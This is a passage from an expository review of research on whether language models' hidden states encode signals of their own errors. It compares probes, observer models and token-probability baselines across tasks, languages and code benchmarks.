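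*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes an extreme case, a task where the correct label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base. For Qwen, a predictor that used only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.983. Adding hidden states to the information already available from the output raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama, compared with 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. A very high AUROC from a hidden-state probe may therefore be weak evidence of self-monitoring if simpler clues would do nearly as well.

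### Is it the same evaluation on another task?

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNLI to see whether their findings were specific to trivia. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They analysed only the 3,395 "neutral" trials, because Gemma endorsed nearly all its answers on the rest. Even on the neutral trials, Gemma was poor at judging its own answers (d' = 0.53). Its confidence ratings barely predicted those judgments (AUROC 0.534), whereas a probe at the line break predicted them with an AUROC of 0.868.

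The researchers then tested each task's probe on the other task:

| Probe trained on | AUROC on TriviaQA verdicts | AUROC on MNLI verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.986 | 0.587 |
| MNLI | 0.934 | 0.868 |

The probe trained on MNLI worked almost as well on trivia as the probe trained on trivia, but the trivia probe performed close to chance on MNLI. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe found a general feature of evaluation that is also present in trivia, while the trivia probe learned something too specific to transfer. This is plausible because a probe uses whatever best separates its training examples. Trivia answers differ in many ways that might help predict a verdict, such as how familiar a name is, so the trivia probe could have given little weight to the shared feature. Most of those clues are missing in MNLI, where every answer is one of three labels.

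The two directions had a cosine of 0.13, which is small but about ten times the typical size for two random directions, so they probably overlap somewhat. The signal for whether Gemma could correct an error did not carry over between the tasks. The cosine for that signal was 0.027, and the probes scored 0.547 and 0.477 on each other's tasks.

Kumaran and colleagues say their replications suggest a "domain-general evaluative mechanism", but they also conclude that the linear directions are largely task-specific. Both could be true if a single routine recorded its results along a different direction for each task. But the evidence for a single routine is weak. The signal appears at the same token in both tasks, but that token is the first one after the complete answer, and several separate evaluators could record their results there. The patching experiments, which come closest to testing the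 process itself, used only TriviaQA.

The transfer from MNLI to trivia is better evidence of something shared, but it concerns Gemma's verdicts, meaning whether it accepts or rejects an answer. Gemma could have a common signal for these verdicts and still spot errors better in one task than in the other.

### Can another model do as well?

A model can evaluate finished answers without having self-knowledge. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted Gemma's verdicts on clearly wrong answers from GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.84. If Gemma judges how well any answer fits a question, another model might judge Gemma's answers just as well.

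Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training models to predict whether an answer was right. They first had Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B each predict both models' success on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both its own success and Llama's better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 72% of MMLU questions right and Llama 66%. When the predictors could not see the answers, they did about equally well.

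They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models together, and compared it with copies trained on one model's record each. Here are the AUROCs on MMLU:

| Model whose answers are judged | Predictor trained on that model | Predictor trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
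| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The first row is the most relevant to self-knowledge because it is the only one in which a model learns to predict itself. That model did worse than the joint predictor, the copy that learned from all eight models. But the joint predictor also had about eight times as many training examples as each of the others, so this comparison cannot show that self-access is worthless. It does show that any advantage from self-access was smaller than the benefit of a larger and more varied record.

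The joint predictor did better when it was given the answer as well as the question, and better still when it was given the full response. In a version given only the chosen letter, removing the name of the model that wrote the answer lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

The predictor also worked on a different dataset. After training only on MMLU, it ranked Llama's TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did (0.896 and 0.895). Its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an average error of 0.105 compared with 0.023, but rescaling them with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. A general error detector may therefore be possible even if models have no general capacity for self-monitoring, because the detector can use its own knowledge to judge whether an answer is right.

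Xiao and colleagues' predictors worked from text, so they could not use anything that appeared only in the answering model's hidden states. Two studies from October 2026 used the hidden states of an observer, a second model that processes the finished text. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a linear probe on an observer's hidden states to detect responses that the supplied passages did not support. The responses came from six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public. Probes on four observers reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers whether a response was unsupported gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, though the researchers tried just one prompt.

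An observer's hidden states can thus contain much more information about errors than its stated judgement does, as Gemma's did when it judged its own answers. But Rathmayr and colleagues did not compare their probes with probes on the hidden states of the models that wrote the responses. Their labels also record whether the passages support a statement, so a true statement that the passages do not mention could count as an error.

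Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared detectors that use a model's own hidden states with detectors that use another model's. The task was to find the exact token where a false or unsupported stretch of text begins. Such tokens are rare, so the paper reports the area under the precision–recall curve, on which guessing scores the share of positive cases. For text by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, guessing would score 0.024. A detector using SmolLM2's own hidden states scored 0.362, and one using the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.471.

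Gemma 2 is the more capable model, which might explain its advantage. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore had SmolLM2 observe the much larger Mistral 7B. The best detector scored 0.242 on SmolLM2's states and 0.221 on Mistral's own. This is weak evidence that the observer was better, because the test contained only 57 onset tokens, the researchers trained each detector only once, and two of the five detector designs did better on Mistral's own states. The result does suggest that a model has no large advantage in finding where errors begin in its own text.

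### The case for privileged access

Models tend to fail on the same questions, which can hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's hidden states that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would succeed would therefore also be right about Llama on about 80% of factual questions, even if it contained no information about Llama.

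To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They had trained the probes on all the questions to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, using hidden states from either that model or another one. The probes read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

The models' own hidden states gave no consistent advantage on the full set of questions, but they did give one on the disagreements when the questions were factual. With four models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, probes on a model's own states beat the best outside probe by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA, averaged over layers, and by 0.015 to 0.025 on HotpotQA, which is also factual. On the mathematics problems in MATH, they scored 0.004 to 0.011 lower than the outside probes.

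The size of the factual advantage depends partly on the test. If an outside probe relies on signs that its own model will succeed, it will make wrong predictions whenever the two models disagree, which exaggerates the advantage. But this effect would be unlikely unless hidden states contained information specific to one model, so it does not undermine the main conclusion. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models also found that a small part of P(IK) was specific to each model.

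The difference between facts and mathematics matters to whether self-monitoring is one skill. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has stored in memory, while success on mathematics problems depends more on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model. Consistent with this, the factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth. If this explanation is right, self-knowledge in this strict sense is tied to tasks that depend on recall. However, the probes used only hidden states from before the answer, so the study could not test whether a model has privileged access when it evaluates an answer it has already written.

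### Answering from memory and from a passage

Many systems retrieve documents and give them to the model with the question, which changes what an error signal can draw on. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, compared signals in Qwen3.5-9B when it answered from memory and when it had supporting passages. They studied four families of signals:

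- hidden states from one layer
- token probabilities
- how strongly each layer's components pushed the model towards the token it wrote
- attention, which measures how much each token draws on the others

They trained detectors on three datasets whose questions require combining several facts. They then tested them on new questions from those datasets and on three held-out datasets of simpler questions. The table shows AUROCs, with the held-out results averaged over the three datasets:

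| Signals in the detector | Memory, familiar datasets | Memory, held-out datasets | Passages, familiar datasets | Passages, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.857 | 0.929 | 0.910 |
| The other three families | 0.832 | 0.826 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Best selected combination | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.932 | 0.925 |

Hidden states were the strongest single family in both settings, but the other families correctly classified between a third and a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector misclassified. Combining families helped most on the held-out datasets.

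Liu and colleagues also retrained the detector with parts of the text removed from its input. Removing the answer tokens hurt performance most, consistent with Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is strongest there. Liu and colleagues conclude that the detector reads correctness almost entirely from the answer, but removing the answer lowered AUROC by only about 0.02 when Qwen was given passages and 0.01 when it answered from memory. In the second case, the detector had little left but the question. Much of the information it needed must therefore have been available in the question tokens, either as an estimate of difficulty or as a sign of whether Qwen had found the fact in memory.

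When the model answered with retrieved passages, the attention signals partly reflected whether the passage supported the answer word for word, so their reliability depended on the quality of the retrieved text. The best detector for Qwen's answers with passages also used signals from its earlier attempt to answer from memory. The best combinations for a second model, Gemma 4, did not need those earlier signals.

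Output probabilities can also carry more information about errors than the token probabilities of a single answer do. Some methods sample ten more answers to each question and measure how far they agree in meaning, which pools the probability of different wordings of the same answer. When Qwen answered TriviaQA questions from memory, the best of these methods reached an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.874 for Liu and colleagues' detector. On PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, the detector scored higher, at 0.924 to 0.884. Qwen answered 71% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so answers that agreed were usually right. Agreement is much less useful when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

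## Does a probe trained on one task find errors on another?

Liu and colleagues' detectors ranked Qwen's answers on held-out datasets about as well as on familiar ones, but all of those datasets consisted of factual questions. Moving a probe from trivia to arithmetic or code is a harder test. The probe should still work if one direction in the hidden states marks errors of every kind.

### How to read a transfer matrix

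Researchers usually train one probe on each task, test every probe on every task, and put the AUROCs in a grid called a transfer matrix. In the example below, the last row and the two probes' scores on their own tasks are Orgad and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B Instruct. The other two numbers are invented.

| Detector | Tested on trivia | Tested on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.85 | 0.70 (invented) |
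| Probe trained on mathematics | 0.60 (invented) | 0.92 |
| Token probabilities, no probe | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Whether a probe counts as transferring to a new task depends on what a study compares it with. The trivia probe scores 0.70 on mathematics, which is well above chance. A probe trained on mathematics reaches 0.92, so the trivia probe misses much of the available signal. It also does slightly worse than token probabilities, which need no training.

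### Ten datasets and a stronger baseline

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on all ten. They did this for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without training to follow instructions. The datasets included factual questions with and without a supporting passage, pronoun puzzles, MNLI, mathematics and the classification of film reviews as positive or negative.

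Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, as in earlier studies that had suggested a universal code for truth. But few of the transferred probes did better than the researchers' best measure based on token probabilities, which scores an answer by its least likely token.

A likely reason is that a model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so a probe trained on those states can pick up much the same information as the probabilities carry. Token probabilities help predict correctness on many tasks, so a probe that tracks them will work on those tasks too, even if the model has no separate representation of errors.

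However, the difference between two AUROCs shows only how much better one method performs than the other. Two detectors that both score 0.70 might catch different errors, and combining them would show whether the probe adds anything. Even a probe that only tracks token probabilities would be using a signal that many tasks share, but that signal is only first-order confidence.

Some probes did beat token probabilities on other tasks. They transferred among sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles) and among tasks that need common sense (WinoBias, Winogrande and MNLI). Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness. But tasks that need similar skills also tend to have similar questions and answers, so we cannot tell from the matrix which similarity explains the transfer. Orgad and colleagues also could not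 explain why probes transferred better from trivia to mathematics than from mathematics to trivia. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between MNLI and trivia.

Orgad and colleagues also counted reversed predictions as transfer. If a probe's AUROC was below 0.5, they subtracted it from 1, so 0.3 became 0.7. This makes sense for testing whether two tasks share a direction, because the direction might be the same with its sign flipped. But without labelled answers from the new task, someone using the probe there would not know to flip its predictions and would trust the wrong answers.

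The rule also makes unrelated probes look better than chance. Suppose three of them score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on a new task. Their average is 0.5, but the rule turns the 0.4 into 0.6, which raises the average to 0.57. The researchers also chose the best layer and token position for each test dataset, which favours transfer. Their negative result is more convincing because they found so little transfer despite these advantages.

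### Seven datasets and the angles between probes

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) examined whether the probes' directions explain such failures. They used seven datasets: three of mostly general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of questions about a passage (SQuAD), one on biology (BioASQ) and two of mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). Their main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B, with probes at the token that ends the answer. Two other models gave similar results.

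Probes transferred well among the three factual datasets but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. That is a loose standard, since a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so two probes with a cosine of 0.3 overlap far more than unrelated ones would.

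Probes with more similar directions transferred better. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity in direction accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues treat differences in direction as the cause of the failures to transfer, but a correlation cannot establish that. The reported p-value of 0.00004 is also too low, because it matches a test that treats all 42 combinations of training and test task as independent, when they involve only seven probes and the 21 angles between them.

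The researchers also trained sparse probes, which give most of the numbers in the hidden state a weight of zero. These worked as well as ordinary probes on their own tasks, but for most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. Probes transferred well between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the sparse probes for those two tasks shared more than 30%.

Low overlap between sparse probes, like perpendicular directions, is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems, because two probes may use different numbers that carry the same information. Even a low overlap can be higher than chance. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the neurons most useful for predicting a model's success on different datasets overlapped more than randomly chosen neurons would.

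Azizian and colleagues then trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. Whichever task they held out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that task. They also used labelled answers from the held-out task to find the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probe directions. This sum also did worse than the held-out task's own probe, so that probe's direction was not just a mixture of the other six.

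A more complex detector performed about as well on held-out tasks as the linear probe trained on the same six tasks. It contained 16 small neural networks and a component that learned which of them to use for each answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more favourable result for training on several datasets, which recovered much of the lost transfer to others.

When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it nearly matched seven separate probes trained on one task each. Adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about equally well. The researchers argue that this supports the view that the probes' directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But seven identical directions would also add up without interference, so the result is not much evidence on its own.

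### New subjects and new languages

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that probes transfer between similar tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should abandon a problem. A probe trained on the school-level word problems in GSM8K worked about as well on the competition problems in OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but still better than every baseline.

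Probes still transfer poorly between very different tasks. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained probes on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. Linear probes on Gemma 3 12B scored 0.55 on trivia, 0.57 on math problems (GSM8K) and 0.51 on medical exam questions. Their own method, which also inserts a few trained vectors into the model's input, raised the trivia score to 0.63 but lowered the math score to 0.52.

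Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, needed only 50 science questions from the ARC-Challenge dataset to find a direction. They subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the one for right answers, then used the result to choose among the options in other multiple-choice tests. The table shows how many percentage points this direction gained or lost compared with choosing the option to which the model gave the highest probability:

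| Test | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The science direction also worked well on history. But on TruthfulQA, a direction from TruthfulQA's own questions gained 38 to 45 points, far more than the science direction. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that factual correctness, avoiding misconceptions and judging whether text is coherent have separate directions.

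The HellaSwag result only weakly supports this, because a direction trained on HellaSwag itself also did worse than the model's probabilities in two of the three models. The study tested whether models represent the right option differently from the wrong ones, which is easier than detecting a model's own errors.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared each probe's accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common label. In a Llama model, probes beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and 15.2 on others. In Gemma and Qwen models, probes did worse on average than the baseline when used on other datasets.

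If failed transfer always meant that two tasks needed separate skills, translating a question should make little difference. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested this with 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic. They trained a small neural network on measures of how each model's hidden states and attention changed between layers, together with token probabilities. Here are its AUROCs:

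| Model | English, trained on English | English, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

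Transfer between languages was nearly perfect in Phi-4-mini and failed completely in SILMA, even though the questions covered the same facts. A model might recall facts differently in each language, but it is at least as likely that the features the detector uses look different in Arabic.

The method calls for some caution because it extends HalluShift, an earlier method that performed near chance in every test in *PARALLAX* (2026). A simpler detector trained directly on hidden states did well in some of the same tests, so that detector might give different results across languages.

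Alansari and colleagues also tested transfer to HalluScore, a harder set of Arabic questions. For four of the six models, a probe trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. For Phi-4-mini, the AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.57. A probe trained on the target task is therefore not always the best one for that task. Phi-4-mini's HalluScore probe may have had too few correct answers to learn from, since the model's published scores imply that it answered only about 9 of the 206 test questions correctly.

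### Moving between kinds of programming error

Programs are useful for studying transfer because researchers can check them by running tests. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe had to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would score 25%. They tested the probes on HumanEval, which has 164 self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use external software libraries.

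The training programs came from four sources: the same benchmark as the test, another benchmark called MBPP+, problems written by a language model, and correct programs from the test benchmark that the researchers had broken with one small edit, such as replacing "+" with "−". The table shows accuracy with the layer that the researchers chose in advance, and then with the layer that turned out to be best:

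| Training programs | BigCodeBench, layer chosen in advance | HumanEval, layer chosen in advance | BigCodeBench, best layer | HumanEval, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, models' failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% | 61.6% | 61.7% |
| MBPP+ | 35.2% | 44.4% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| Problems written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% | 40.5% | 53.3% |
| Same benchmark, single-edit bugs | 19.6% | 47.6% | 36.8% | 57.3% |

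The last row is the most informative because only the kind of error changed, while the programming tasks and the models stayed the same. On BigCodeBench, the probe trained on single-edit bugs scored 83.3% on new bugs of that kind, but below chance on programs that models had written. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even within one skill. On HumanEval, the same change lowered the score by only about 5 points.

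Ribeiro and colleagues had expected single-edit bugs to help, because the right and wrong programs would differ only in the error. They suggest that a direction that distinguishes a program from a buggy copy is poorly suited to comparing programs that solve a problem in different ways.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports more positive results. Its probes transferred between BigCodeBench and another code benchmark, and in one case a transferred probe did slightly better than one trained on the benchmark used for testing. The study concludes that the signal is not entirely task-specific, though both benchmarks involve writing code.

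Even when tested on the task it was trained on, a probe may detect code errors little better than the model's own confidence does. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising hard problems. For DiffuCoder, a model that writes code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text, the probe scored 0.842 and a measure of the model's confidence scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covered only 19 problems, but a study that compared transferred probes only with chance would not show how well confidence performs.

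### Explanations other than separate skills

The results on translated questions and single-edit bugs show that a probe can fail to transfer for reasons other than the model having separate skills. Researchers have tested some of these reasons better than others.

A probe may fail on a new task because the answers have a different format. A trivia answer may be a single name and a mathematics answer a page of working, so the last token of each could carry different information even if the model judged both answers in the same way. On TriviaQA, where models wrote their own answers, Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among five answers and got an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. They attribute this failure to format, but did not test that explanation by training a direction on answers in the same format.

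*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) changed the format but not the task. Models judged proposed answers to MMLU questions by replying yes or no, choosing between two letters, or writing a sentence. A linear readout trained on the yes-or-no replies worked almost as well on the other formats as readouts trained on those formats, with a largest loss of 0.035 AUROC across four models. This suggests that the format of a judgement matters little, but the study did not compare short answers with long worked solutions.

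Even tasks with the same format may not share an error signal. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured how hidden states changed while a reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions. These changes differed greatly between right and wrong answers in mathematics and physics, but much less in history and law. A probe that relied on this difference would do worse on history than on physics, though the study did not test whether probes transfer between subjects.

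The instructions in the prompt also affect transfer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on true and false arithmetic statements and tested them on simple factual ones. Without instructions, probes trained on one arithmetic task averaged 0.96, but probes trained on another transferred weakly. When the prompt asked the model to assess whether the statement was true, the averages rose to 1.00 for the first task and 0.96 for the second. Tasks that look separate may therefore share a direction when the model has to make the same kind of judgement in each. Even with instructions, the probes failed on harder tasks.

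Azizian and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of Qwen's hidden states. Most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison. They suggest that this is why probes fail to transfer between tasks.

Clustering alone cannot explain a low AUROC. Suppose trivia answers have hidden states near (0, 0) and arithmetic answers near (10, 0), and being right adds 1 to the second number in both. The clusters are far apart, yet a probe that uses only the second number works perfectly on both. Transfer fails only if correctness changes the hidden state differently in each cluster, and the map does not show whether this happens.

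Clustering could cause more trouble when researchers train one probe on several tasks. If a model gets most arithmetic questions right and most obscure trivia questions wrong, the probe can do well by recognising the task, which won't help it find errors within a new task. Subtracting each task's average hidden state before training would remove this clue to the task.

A probe may rank answers well on a new task but give them all higher or lower scores than on the original task, so the old threshold between "right" and "wrong" no longer works. This could explain some of the poor results for Gemma and Qwen in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, which measured accuracy. It cannot explain low AUROCs, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

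Azizian and colleagues tested whether a better threshold could keep their probes from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on a held-out task. With the default threshold, the probe accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious threshold, based on how scores varied among the training tasks, reduced the average to 9%. But because the probe ranked answers poorly, the stricter threshold also reduced the share of right answers it accepted, from 52% to 24%.

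Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features separately for English and Arabic to give them the same distribution in both languages. SILMA's detectors still scored below 0.5, so a simple difference in scale was not the main problem.

The most informative layer varies by task. In Mrykhin and Malykh's study, for probes that read activations near the end of the answer, the median best layer was 15 layers from the end of the model for trivia and 3 for medical questions. A probe could therefore fail on a new task because it reads the wrong layer for that task.

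The choice of layer explains part of the loss that Ribeiro and colleagues found on BigCodeBench, but not all of it. A probe trained on MBPP+ scored 21.5 points lower than one trained on BigCodeBench itself when the layer was chosen in advance, and 12.4 points lower when each probe used its best layer. For the probe trained on single-edit bugs, using real attempts from BigCodeBench to choose the layer raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. The choice of layer explains even less of Orgad and colleagues' result, because they had already chosen the layer to suit each test dataset.

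Probes may transfer poorly because they are trained on too few examples and learn accidental features of the training task. This is a concern for Alansari and colleagues' study, which had about 600 training examples per dataset. But Mrykhin and Malykh used at least 6,000 examples from each dataset, and their probes still transferred poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues tried training on every available single-edit bug instead of one per task. Accuracy on new bugs of that kind rose from 83.3% to 85.9%, but accuracy on BigCodeBench's real attempts stayed at about 19%. More examples of the same kind therefore seem unlikely to solve the problem, though more varied examples might.

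The fitting method can matter more than the amount of data. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, subtracting the average hidden state of wrong programs from that of right ones generally worked better than finding the direction in which the pairs varied most. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment* found that the best transfer to other formats required a stronger fitting penalty than the best accuracy on yes-or-no replies did. Researchers who tune a probe only on its training task may therefore underestimate how well probes can transfer.

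### Features from the mechanism that solves the task

An ordinary probe can use any feature that happens to correlate with right answers in its training data. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead looked for features that the model uses to solve the task. They studied Llama 3 8B on five tasks whose mechanisms researchers already at least partly understood.

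One task asks whether an item's price lies between two others. For example, $7 lies between $5 and $10. The model has to check that the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, and earlier research had found where its hidden states store the results of these checks. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, Huang and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the part of the hidden state that should contain the result of a check.
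2. Copy that part into the model while it processes another question, one that it is known to answer correctly.
3. See whether the model's output changes as the mechanism predicts.
4. Repeat this with several other questions. The more often the output matches the prediction, the more likely the new answer is to be right.

The researchers then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency, the language or the wording. Their method was the best predictor of correctness in 8 of 10 changed settings. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, their method reached an AUROC of 0.86, while an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt and the best measure based on token probabilities both reached 0.63.

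Part of the method's advantage came from where in the model it took its measurements. In another task, the model had to identify which of two named people had received something. After the researchers changed the language of the names, an ordinary probe scored 0.61 at the end of the prompt and 0.81 on the features that the mechanism used. Many features predicted correctness before the change, but few still did afterward, and those few tended to affect the model's answer.

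This could help explain why ordinary probes transfer so poorly, but Huang and colleagues changed conditions only within each task. The features that compare prices would not help check a trivia answer, so the more robust predictor is also more closely tied to its task. The procedure of checking whether the model's usual mechanism has run might generalise, but it requires researchers to know the mechanism. Huang and colleagues had only a very incomplete account of the mechanism for MMLU, whose subjects range from international law to abstract algebra. Under the original conditions on MMLU, the method scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for token probabilities.

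## Shared and task-bound directions inside the same model

When a probe fails on a new task, we learn that its direction doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on that task. Another direction might still separate them on both tasks, but training a probe on only one task doesn't favor a direction that also works on the other.

### Two perpendicular probes and one common direction

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, so we can plot it as a point. On trivia, wrong answers cluster around (0, 0) and correct answers around (2, 0). On arithmetic, wrong answers also cluster around (0, 0), but correct answers cluster around (0, 2). Within each cluster, both numbers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.

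The best trivia probe uses only the first number, and the best arithmetic probe uses only the second. Their directions are perpendicular, and each probe does no better than chance on the other's task. On both tasks, right answers tend to lie further along the diagonal running up and to the right than wrong ones do, so a probe that adds the two numbers works on both. Its AUROC would be 0.84 on each task, compared with 0.92 for each single-number probe on its own task, because it also picks up noise from the number that carries no signal for that task.

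The diagonal here is only the sum of two unrelated signals, but a real shared signal could produce the same AUROCs. Suppose being right raises the first number by 1.4 on both tasks, while it lowers the second by 1.4 on trivia and raises it by 1.4 on arithmetic. The two best probes are again perpendicular, but now the first number alone works for both tasks. This is the earlier drawing rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, and rotating the probes with it leaves their performance unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from AUROCs alone whether a model has one shared signal or several separate ones that a probe has added up.

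### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a common direction in 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, from trivia to summarising news. They paired each question or prompt with right and wrong answers, many of the wrong ones written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Llama 2 7B read these answers, so the study measured whether a model represents the truth of text it is given, not whether it detects its own errors.

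A probe trained only on TruthfulQA classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54% of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%. Liu and colleagues then trained probes on at least 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight. They did this in three ways, which differ in how much the probe had already seen of the task:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages | Asking the model |
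|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks only | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Also other datasets from the tested task | 71.4% | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| Also the tested dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% | 68.7% |

Only the top row tests on held-out tasks. Accuracy there rose from 54% to about 70%, so the wider training improved generalization to new tasks. In the bottom row, the training data included the tested dataset, so the result shows that one direction can fit many datasets at once, but not that it would work on anything new. For logistic regression, the 10-point gap between the two rows roughly measures how much useful information was specific to a task or dataset.

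Adding more tasks generally improved accuracy, but 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Still, the direction may not have added much to what a better model could report when asked. With Llama 2 13B, the best probe got 73.9% on held-out tasks, and asking the model got 72.7%.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and fewer datasets: TruthfulQA, science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and claims to verify (FEVER). The joint training always left out the tested dataset. The table shows AUROCs for six of the eight models, averaged over every dataset except TruthfulQA. The final column averages separate results, from a slightly different setup, for probes trained on the tested dataset.

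| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on the three other datasets | Trained on the tested dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

In the five newer models, all trained to follow instructions, joint training recovered most of what the TruthfulQA probe had missed. The older GPT-2 models barely gained. They are smaller and were not trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear from this study which difference matters.

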